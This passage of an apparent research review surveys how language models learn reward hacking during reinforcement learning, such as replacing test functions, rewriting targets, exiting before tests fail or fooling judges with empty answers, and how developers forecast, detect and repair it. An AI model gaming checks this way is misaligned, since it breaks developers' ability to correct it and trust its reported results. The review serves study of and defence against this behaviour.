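At the start, the model could solve only 20% of the programming problems in these runs. Wong and colleagues also trained it on an equally large set of easier problems, of which it could initially solve 49%. Hacking emerged in all ten runs on the original set but in only six of the ten on the easier set, where it also started about 70 steps later on average. With so few runs, a split at least this uneven would occur about 9% of the time even if difficulty had no effect, but runs in which a monitor penalised suspected hacking showed the same trend.

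The researchers extended all the easy runs from 400 to 800 steps to check whether four of the ten were clean only because training had stopped too soon. Hacking rates hardly changed in any run.

The model probably gained too little from the loophole once it could solve more problems honestly. It had plenty of opportunity to learn honest solutions, having seen each problem about six times by step 400 and about 13 times by step 800. A failure to discover the loophole is an unlikely explanation, because the model would have tried it about 90 times in 400 steps at the original rate.

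The learning rate schedule is another possible explanation. It was a cosine schedule, which normally brings the learning rate close to zero by the planned end of a run. If the rate stayed low after step 400, the model could barely have changed in the second half of the run, however much reward the loophole offered. A fair test of longer training would keep the learning rate high throughout.

### What the model learned before reinforcement learning

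In *Countdown-Code*, a model has to combine a set of numbers into an expression that equals a target. It returns one file with its solution and another with the test, so it can cheat by changing the target or making the test accept anything. Of the eight models trained with reinforcement learning in this environment, only two, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to cheat. Both began cheating when their honest performance levelled off.

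The researchers then added a common preparatory step, training a model on a stronger model's solutions. They collected solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. About 190 of these (1.2%) passed only because o4-mini had cheated when it couldn't find an answer.

After studying these solutions, the models still almost never cheated. Once reinforcement learning started, however, several began cheating within 100 steps, and in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B cheating peaked at 80% to 90% of answers. When the researchers removed the cheating solutions before the preparatory step, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hardly cheated throughout the run. This is strong evidence that those solutions caused the cheating, since the rest of the model's training was the same.

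Llama 3.1 8B never started cheating, and the cheating rates of Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%. *Countdown-Code* also describes a test of whether smaller models needed more examples, using 2,000 solutions, of which 5%, 10% or 20% contained cheating. Three small models started cheating later with the 5% share than with the higher shares. In Llama 3.2 3B, the rate eventually reached about 80% with all three shares, so the share affected only the timing. In Qwen2.5-3B, the share also affected the final rate, which levelled off at 19% with the 5% share and at 45% to 52% with the higher shares.

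Llama 3.2 3B cheated far more after training on the 5% version than after training on the original set, even though the 5% version contained fewer cheating solutions (100 versus 190). For this model, the amount of cheating apparently depended on the share of cheating examples in the training set, not their number.

The examples also influenced which loophole the models used. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had been trained on o4-mini's solutions, almost always rewrote the test. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone, changed the target to a number it could reach and never rewrote the test. A model that has made 175 instead of 57 is only a small step from writing 175 as the target, which may be why this loophole could emerge without examples.

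### Descriptions instead of examples

A model may also read about a loophole without seeing anyone use it. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, tested this at the UK AI Security Institute while trying to reproduce an Anthropic experiment. They used programming contest problems with three known loopholes, one of which was to end the program with a success code before the tests could fail.

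In some runs, the researchers described the loopholes in the prompt and asked the model not to use them. In others, they first trained the model on about 70,000 artificial articles, papers and blog posts about them, and did not mention the loopholes in the prompt. They tested two sizes each of Olmo 3, an open model family, and GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight model family.

| Where the model learned about the loopholes | Olmo 3 | GPT-OSS |
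|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Learned to hack in most runs | Learned to hack in most runs |
| Artificial documents | Learned to hack | Did not learn to hack |
| Both | Learned to hack | Learned to hack |

Before reinforcement learning, the documents had only a small effect on behaviour. Without a hint in the prompt, the original models never used the loopholes, and the models trained on the documents did so extremely rarely. This small change was enough for reinforcement learning to increase loophole use in Olmo 3 but not in GPT-OSS, and Golechha and colleagues do not explain the difference. One possible reason is that OpenAI had already fully trained GPT-OSS as an assistant, while the Olmo 3 models were at an earlier stage of training.

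Two other settings affected the speed. Prompts that encouraged hacking led to the earliest uptake. A smaller KL penalty, which charges the model for departing from its original behaviour, also made hacking appear sooner. In theory, if the exploit earns D more than the alternative and β is the size of the penalty, the best policy under the penalty multiplies the exploit's original odds by

e^(D/β)

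With D = 1 and β = 0.02, one of the values in the experiment, this factor is about 5 × 10²¹. A penalty of that size can delay an exploit but offers almost no protection in the long run, unless the exploit's original odds are practically zero.

Hacking did not always last. One run with the larger Olmo model learned to hack, then its reward collapsed to almost nothing. With further training, it learned to hack again, more reliably. Golechha and colleagues saw this in several long runs and have no explanation. A researcher who began observing such a run after the collapse would have recorded a much later onset.

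### When reinforcement learning did not find the exploit

The non-profit research group EleutherAI had much more trouble getting models to hack. *Investigating reward hacking* describes the group's environment, which has about 750 programming problems and 26 types of exploit, each with its own faulty checker. The group tried many kinds of reinforcement learning on Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, but the models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. In one run, the gap between the faulty checkers' scores and those of a secure checker grew one-fifth as fast as the reward, and part of the gap came from honest programs whose bugs the faulty checkers had missed.

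Qwen3-4B, a smaller model of the same family, learned to replace the test function within 100 steps. The environments may explain the difference. In the experiment by Wong and colleagues, one trick worked on every problem, so each success could make the model more likely to use it on all the others. In the other experiment, 26 exploits were spread over 750 problems, so each exploit worked on only about 29 problems on average. Success with one exploit would help with the others only if the model learned to look for loopholes in general.

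A second experiment suggests that Qwen3 models do not easily form that habit. EleutherAI trained models on examples of 13 exploits and tested them on the other 13. When told to look for exploits, Qwen3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of them. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS still used about 25%, but Qwen3 used fewer than 5%. An exploit's baseline rate therefore depends on the model's tendency to look for exploits as well as its ability to find them.

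Some exploits are so rare that a model takes a long time to discover them. Lyu and colleagues planted empty answers in their model's fine-tuning data because the original model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, hardly ever produced them. Only 19 of its 174,760 answers belonged to any of the 14 kinds that can fool a judge. At 256 answers per step, one would appear about every 36 steps, and the judge might not accept it. Without planted examples, the model did not begin to exploit the judge within 300 steps. Prime Intellect's idea of a long search phase makes more sense for such exploits than for "copper".

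In one case, the exploit appeared comparatively late and involved a flaw that nobody had planted. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) describes training on mathematics problems with a small language model as the judge. After about 450 iterations, the judge's scores diverged sharply from those of GPT-4o, a stronger model used as a check, and performance later collapsed. The researchers had specially trained this judge to grade answers, and the version without that training caused no such problem. When Lyu and colleagues tested both versions, the trained one accepted a lone opening brace as correct on 63% of problems and the untrained one on 13%, although the trained one was more accurate on real answers.

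### Why agents trained from scratch take longer

Converting steps into attempts makes these results easier to compare with earlier ones.

| Exploit | Event | Attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Using the word "copper" | Half of stories contain it | 5,760 |
| Replacing the test function | Exploits outnumber correct answers | About 20,000 to 26,000 |
| Leaving out the box around a final answer, with a judge built to accept this | Onset | 38,400 |
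| Box surfing | First reported | 380 million |

Box surfing took about 15,000 times as many attempts as replacing the test function. The gap is smaller if we count individual choices, because an answer could contain up to 1,536 tokens (words or parts of words), while an episode of hide-and-seek lasted 240 time steps. Even if every answer had used all 1,536 tokens, the number of time steps for box surfing would still be over 2,000 times the number of tokens the model wrote.

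Much of this difference comes from pretraining, in which a model learns to predict vast amounts of text. The hide-and-seek agents were not pretrained. Suppose a replacement for the test function takes six tokens, and a model with random weights picks each one from a vocabulary of 150,000. The chance of writing it is about 1 in 10³¹, so no realistic amount of training would produce it by chance. A pretrained model has already learned how to define a function and what a test looks like. For Qwen3-4B, this raised the rate to roughly 1 in 1,000.

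The count of attempts also leaves out pretraining. Programmers had found ways to fool tests long before these models existed, and some of their code and discussions probably ended up in the training text, so people had in effect already done much of the search for loopholes.

The short onsets also reflect what researchers can practically study. EleutherAI gave up on its reinforcement learning runs because hacking emerged too slowly. Golechha and colleagues got consistent hacking only after improving their training system and changing the data. Most of the planted loopholes were simple, and nearly all of the runs ended within 800 steps. In a run that short, researchers can't distinguish a loophole that the model would start using after 5,000 steps from one it would never use.

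## Can the onset of an exploit be predicted or delayed?

In one programming environment, researchers can predict the onset of a known loophole to within about 11%. They have also roughly doubled the time before onset by reordering the training problems. Both results depend on having already watched models use that loophole. The researchers have not tested these methods on an exploit that designers did not foresee, such as box surfing.

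### Simulating a run before training

Deng and colleagues recorded 325 training runs, which took about 9,000 GPU-hours and produced more than 19.3 million rollouts. The runs covered 33 recipes, each a combination of a starting model, an order of training problems and settings such as the learning rate. The starting models were Qwen3 with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters, and the tasks were programming problems from LeetCode. In 305 runs the model could replace the test function, and in the other 20 it could memorise the examples in the prompt.

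Their simulator, SimHack, contains no language model. For each problem it stores three probabilities: that an answer is correct, that it is a hack, and that it is anything else. A prediction works as follows:

1. Before training, sample the target model's answers to every problem to estimate the starting probabilities. For the test-function loophole, the researchers used 1,024 answers per problem.
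2. Take the problems that the recipe schedules for the next update, and draw the planned number of answers to each at random from its three probabilities.
3. Compare each answer's reward with the rewards of other answers to the same problem, as GRPO does.
4. Adjust the probabilities for all problems, including those outside the batch, according to which behaviours earned more than average.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the run ends, and note when hacks first make up half of the sampled answers.

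The timing of the first hacks depends on chance, so each simulation gives a different onset. The researchers ran 100 simulations per recipe to get a distribution of likely onsets.

The adjustment in step 4 follows the rule

S_new ∝ α(B) · S + β(B)

where S is the probability of a behaviour on one problem and B is the batch of sampled answers. The multiplier α strengthens or weakens what the model already tends to do on that problem. The added term β can raise a behaviour that the model has hardly ever shown there, because the behaviour earned reward on other problems. In practice, SimHack applies the rule to changes in log-odds, which keeps every probability between 0 and 1. If rewarded hacks elsewhere in the batch add 0.7 to the log-odds of hacking on some problem, for example, a probability of 0.1% becomes 0.2%.

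SimHack gives each problem two short lists of numbers, one for how strongly it influences the other problems and one for how strongly they influence it. This avoids using a separate effect for every pair of the 992 problems, which would require almost a million numbers. SimHack learns the lists from a few reference runs by adjusting the numbers until the predicted behaviour at each step matches the recorded behaviour.

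### How accurate were the predictions?

In the main test, Deng and colleagues fitted SimHack to ten runs of the smaller model, all with the same recipe, and then predicted the onset in the larger model for eight recipes. They repeatedly split the ten real runs of each target recipe in half, using the median onset of five runs as the true value and the median of the other five as a rival prediction.

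| Recipe for the larger model | Error of SimHack | Error of five real runs |
|---|---|---|
| Random order, lower learning rate | 0% | 0% |
| Random order, first version | 13% | 17% |
| Random order, second version | 14% | 28% |
| Most often hacked problems first | 8% | 27% |
| Most often hacked problems last | 18% | 45% |
| Easiest problems first | 10% | 9% |
| 32 rollouts per problem | 19% | 40% |
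| 64 rollouts per problem | 8% | 22% |
| Average | 11.3% | 23.5% |

Onset varies so much between runs that the median of five real runs is a noisy estimate. SimHack could be more accurate because its 100 simulations average out much of the noise. It also ranked the recipes better, with a correlation of 0.85 between predicted and actual order, compared with 0.67 for the five real runs.

The zeros in the top row probably mean that hacking never reached half of the rollouts. When that happens, the researchers record the last step as the onset, so any method that predicts no onset has zero error. Excluding the recipe in that row, the average errors are 12.9% and 26.9%.

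A cautious developer cares more about the runs in which the exploit appears early than about the median. Deng and colleagues therefore also predicted the step by which the exploit has appeared in a fifth of runs, and penalised overestimates four times as heavily as underestimates. On this measure SimHack barely beat predictions from five real runs, with a loss of 7.9% against 8.3%, and it did worse on three of the eight recipes.

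The ten reference runs took about 133 GPU-hours. A single run of the larger model takes about 49, so running each of the eight recipes five times would take nearly 2,000. SimHack also needs the initial sampling, about a million answers for the test-function loophole, but developers do this only once per starting model.

The reference and target runs shared the same problems and the same loophole. For the other loophole, the researchers refitted the simulator on runs in which models had memorised the examples. A developer therefore has to let a small model exploit a flaw several times before SimHack can forecast when a larger model will exploit it.

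### What moved the onset?

More rollouts per problem made hacking take over at an earlier update step, but not necessarily after fewer attempts. A run with 64 rollouts per problem makes four times as many attempts per update as a run with 16, so hacking takes over after fewer attempts only if it does so in less than a quarter as many updates.

Putting easy problems first also made the onset earlier. The baseline hacking rate was a poor predictor of when onset would occur. A model that hacked more often before training could take much longer to reach onset than one that rarely hacked, and the same starting model reached onset at very different times under different training recipes.

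This can be reconciled with Prime Intellect's keyword experiments, in which common words spread much sooner than rare ones. Those experiments changed only the rewarded word and kept the model, prompt and training settings the same, so little except the word's baseline rate could affect how fast it spread. When the company kept the word the same and changed how it scored the main task, the onset moved from step 38 to step 77.

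Both results can hold under the logarithmic law of amplification. Suppose one model hacks in 1% of its answers and its odds of hacking grow by 5% per update. It reaches onset, at 50%, after about 94 updates. A model that starts at 0.1%, but whose odds grow by 15% per update, reaches onset after about 49. Differences in honest ability, learning rate or problem order can change the growth rate.

An average baseline rate also doesn't show how hacks are distributed across problems. A rate of 1% could mean that the model hacks every problem once in 100 attempts, or that it hacks one problem in 100 every time and never hacks the others. In the second case, every answer to the hacked problem would earn the same reward, so GRPO would not reinforce the hack. The baseline rate is therefore much more useful for comparing exploits within one model and task than for comparing models or recipes.

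### Estimating exploits too rare to sample

Ordinary sampling can't measure the starting rate of a very rare exploit. EleutherAI tried importance sampling, which makes a rare event artificially common and then corrects for having done so. The researchers trained a copy of a model, the donor, to write exploits without reasoning first. When they let the donor reason again, it often wrote reasoning that led to an exploit. They gave the opening words of this reasoning to the original model, let it finish the answer, and calculated

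estimated rate = average of [E × p(opening) / q(opening)]

where E is 1 if the answer contains an exploit and 0 otherwise, p is the probability that the original model would write the opening, and q is the probability that the donor would. Suppose the donor writes a certain opening in 10% of attempts and the original model writes it in 0.01%. Each exploit that follows from it then counts as only one-thousandth of an exploit.

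EleutherAI tested this on GPT-OSS 20B while training it on examples of exploits. The training was supervised, meaning the model imitated the examples and received no reward, so it did not discover exploits by trial and error. The researchers measured the true rates by sampling about 20,000 answers.

| Training step | Estimated exploit rate | Measured exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000003% | 0.03% |
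| 6 | 0.005% | 0.3% |
| 15 | 0.000005% | 0.45% |
| 44 | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| 100 | 110% | 44% |

The early estimates were too low by two to five orders of magnitude. A developer who relied on them might have concluded that an exploit would never appear in a run of 100,000 rollouts, when it was already occurring once in a few thousand. A rate cannot exceed 100%, so the estimate above that shows how noisy the method is.

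The estimates were low mainly because early exploits looked accidental. EleutherAI searched the model's reasoning for words such as "cheat" and "bypass". At step 15, 62.5% of the exploits had no such words in their reasoning, and the model seemed simply to have written poor code that the flawed checker accepted. At step 44, the share was only 17%. The donor's openings discussed exploits from the start, so the method measured deliberate exploitation and missed accidental exploits.

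The trend in the estimates was more informative than their size. EleutherAI used the slope over the first few checkpoints to predict whether each type of exploit would ever exceed 10% of answers. With data up to about step 14, the six cases that later passed 10% all had steeper slopes than the ten that did not. But eight of those ten came from models trained on unrelated data and were easy to tell apart from the six. The other two, from the model trained on exploits, were a harder test. Random scores would rank both below the six about once in 28 tries, so the result is encouraging but rests on two cases.

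Even without reinforcement learning, harder exploits tended to appear later. Four exploit types did not appear in any sample until step 25, and these generally required more complicated code, such as a hook that reads the expected answers while the test program is running.

### Warning signs before hacking begins

Beigi and colleagues looked for an earlier signal in what a model had learned about the tests. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B on programming contest problems with three loopholes. A program could return an object that compares as equal to anything, exit before the tests could fail, or add a configuration file that changed how the tests ran.

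At each checkpoint, they showed the model a submitted solution and asked whether it solved the task, whether the flawed tests would accept it, and how it might pass without solving the task. Two other language models graded the replies. The abilities appeared in this order:

| Event | Training step |
|---|---|
| The model can judge whether a solution is correct | 27 |
| It can predict whether the flawed tests will accept a solution | 47 |
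| It can explain how to exploit the gap between the two | 103 |
| Sustained hacking, in at least 25% of answers | 164 |

The researchers call the combination PRIME, short for "proxy reward internalization and mechanistic exploitation". Their score is the share of known hacks on which the model shows all three abilities. It passed 0.35 at about step 124, roughly 40 steps before sustained hacking began, and reached 0.55 about 20 steps before.

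The ability to judge correctness is a poor alarm on its own, because a model learning to program honestly should acquire it too. The combined score is more specific. Among checkpoints where fewer than 5% of answers were hacks, the hack rate 20 steps later was 5% for those with low scores and 37% for those with high scores. However, the high-scoring checkpoints may simply have been closer to 5% already. A direct comparison between the score and an alarm triggered by a low hack rate would be more convincing. If the odds of hacking grow by 7% per step, as they did for the test-function exploit, an alarm at 2% would come about 41 steps before the rate reached 25%, which is about as much warning as the PRIME score gave.

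The score has an advantage where developers can't easily recognise hacks in the model's answers. Reading the model's written reasoning was a weaker substitute, because the reasoning omitted about a third of the exploit explanations that the model gave when asked directly. The researchers also found patterns in the network's activations that matched the three abilities and appeared a few steps before them. When they removed these patterns, hacking fell by 26 percentage points but accuracy on ordinary programming tasks fell only from 61% to 59%, so the patterns probably contribute to the hacking.

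As in EleutherAI's experiment, hacking became more deliberate over time. At step 40, the model's reasoning treated 82% of a fixed set of hacks as correct solutions. By step 200, this had dropped to 14%, and in 74% of cases the model acknowledged that the output was wrong. A monitor that looks for stated intent to cheat is therefore likely to miss hacks early in training, when intervening would be easiest.

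### Finding the onset in training logs

Wang and colleagues built a language-model agent that reads the logs of a CHERRL run and dates the onset of hacking. The agent sees each prompt, answer, total score and set of grading criteria, but nobody tells it which feature earns the hidden bonus. It compares early answers with late ones, guesses what the model is exploiting, and then searches the steps in between to find where the pattern began. The best version gave these dates:

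| Run | Reference onset | Agent's date |
|---|---|---|
| Medical questions, friendly tone | 68 | 75 |
| Medical questions, certain words | 91 | 86 |
| Instructions, certain words | 116 | 132 |
| Instructions, three-part format | 301 | 383 |
| Medical questions, self-praise | 460 | 454 |
| Instructions, self-praise | 478 | 482 |

Five of the six dates were within 16 steps of the reference. The sixth was 82 steps late, but still within the range of steps 301 to 443 that different thresholds gave for that run.

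These dates do not show how soon the agent would have raised an alarm during a live run. It read the logs of finished runs, so it could recognise the exploit in late answers, where it was obvious, and then trace it back to earlier ones. At step 75 of a live run, it would have had only the first faint examples. Every run in the test also contained established hacking, so the test did not measure how often the agent would raise false alarms.

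A simpler monitor, which checked three answers at each of 16 evenly spaced steps, missed the hacking in three of the six runs. Showing it the scores did not help. The agent cost about five cents per run, so a developer could afford to repeat the analysis many times during training. No one has tested whether repeating it would find an exploit early enough.

### Loopholes that nobody has found yet

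All these methods benefited from the experimenters' knowledge of the loopholes. SimHack needs a program to label answers as hacks. EleutherAI trained its donor on examples of exploits, and the PRIME score uses a collection of known hacks. The log-reading agent had the least help, but the planted features all left visible patterns in text.

None of these methods would have been easy to apply to hide-and-seek. Before the first seeker rode a box, there were no examples to label or imitate, and the agents could not answer questions. A log reader might have noticed seekers standing on moving boxes, but only after they had started doing it.

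Developers can look for loopholes before training. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes fuzzing the reward checker, which means feeding it many unusual answers to see whether it accepts any wrong ones. This could reveal, for example, that a checker runs only the tests the model can see.

*Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) automates both the search for loopholes and their repair. One language model tries to pass a task's checker without doing the task, a second repairs the checker, and a third confirms that a legitimate solution still passes. The cycle repeats because a task can have several loopholes. For example, one of the tasks required a virtual display with three resolutions. Models passed its checker using fake software packages, a fake process or a fake program that printed the resolutions, and blocking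 any one of these methods left the others available.

*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) applies the method on a larger scale. The researchers found exploits in 22% of the tasks they audited, then used weaker models to repair checkers and stronger ones to attack them. Claude Opus 5 could initially exploit 295 tasks, and after the repairs it failed in all three of its attempts on 201 of them (68.1%). Three failures are weak evidence for any single task, because they are consistent with a success rate as high as 63%. When the attacker could read the checker's code, it still succeeded in 63% of attempts on one set of tasks, down from 99%.

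Such a search can find loopholes that nobody knew about, which none of the forecasting methods has done. But an audit makes a few dozen attempts per task, while a training run may make 100,000 attempts with a policy that keeps changing. The audit could easily miss an exploit that depends on a skill the model hasn't learned yet.

### Stopping early

The simplest response is to end training before the exploit takes over. How much this sacrifices depends on how much the model's ability to do the intended task is still improving. In the run that Beigi and colleagues describe, the share of answers that passed a complete set of tests peaked at 49% near step 100 and later fell to 12%. Stopping at step 100 would have produced a better model than continuing. Sustained hacking began at step 164, so waiting for it before stopping would have missed the peak.

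To find that peak, a developer needs a reliable measure of honest performance. If running the complete tests on every answer takes little enough compute, training on them makes more sense. Otherwise, the developer can run them occasionally or stop training at a point that is safe according to SimHack's forecast. If the forecast is too early, the model misses useful training, and if it is too late, the model learns the exploit.

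Developers can also return to an earlier checkpoint. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a case from February 2026, during the training of Claude Mythos Preview. The model had begun to address notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and to pile up disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the environments and resumed from a checkpoint saved before the behaviour appeared.

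This works only if someone notices the hacking in time. Anthropic says it did not detect Claude Sonnet 3.7's tendency to hack until late in training, and the hacking may have started much earlier.

### Repairing the loophole

Fixing a loophole lets training continue, but a model that has already learned to hack may move to another. Beigi and colleagues copied their model at step 180, when about 40% of its answers were hacks, and continued training under different rewards. When they closed two of the three loopholes, the model switched to the third and was using it in 49% to 61% of its answers within 60 steps.

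With a reward based on the complete tests, the hack rate fell from 40% to 6% in 20 steps and then to 3%. The PRIME score stayed at about 0.73, so the model could still explain the exploits it now rarely used. After 80 steps, the researchers restored the flawed tests, and sustained hacking returned in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. They think the retained knowledge may explain this rapid return. Another possible explanation is that the model was still hacking in 3% of its answers when the flawed tests came back. At the growth rate of the test-function exploit, a rise from 3% to 25% would take only about 35 steps. Under either explanation, resuming from a checkpoint saved before the hacking began is safer than resuming from a model that has stopped hacking.

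Repairs can also do harm. In one experiment by Zhong and colleagues, the repairing model blocked a legitimate way of loading code along with the exploits, because the repair was checked against only one honest solution, which did not need to load code that way. Prime Intellect added a rule against words containing the letter "v", which ruled out the secretly rewarded word "silver". Hacking increased, apparently because the rule made the main task harder and left the hidden bonus as the easiest way to gain reward.

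The largest burden is the work of finding and fixing flaws in thousands of environments. By spring 2026, Anthropic was creating environments faster than its systems could vet them, and loopholes and set-up errors appeared faster than staff could fix them. In April the company froze changes to its training environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of those in use for problems including reward hacking and broken tasks, and reinstated them only after fixing them. Some flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have because human reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. In a later assessment of its security incidents, Anthropic said that reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models advance.

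### Changing the order of problems

Reordering the problems requires no repair or new tests. Deng and colleagues designed a collection of orders by hand, used SimHack to select the four most promising, and trained models on them. Hacking became dominant 96.6% later, on average, than with four ordinary orders. Before onset, the models also wrote correct code without hacking 4.7% more often in relative terms.

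The comparison somewhat favors the selected orders. One of the four ordinary orders put easy problems first and another put the most often hacked problems first, so the average delay relative to a random order could be smaller. The researchers also designed the candidate orders to delay hacking, so some of the delay is due to their designs rather than the simulator.

SimHack can also identify the problems where rewarding a hack most increases hacking on other problems. In the environment that allowed memorisation, the hack on the top-ranked problem was a program that returned fixed answers for three grid sizes and zero for everything else. Such programs were at first much rarer than ordinary wrong answers that happened to pass the examples, but they later dominated training. A developer with limited time could inspect the top-ranked problems first.

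A lower learning rate or fewer rollouts per problem may also delay the onset, but both can slow honest learning. Reordering did not slow it in this experiment, but the loophole remained open. Moving the onset from step 100 to step 197 keeps the exploit from taking over in a run that ends at step 150, but the exploit will probably take over if the developer extends the run to 400 steps.
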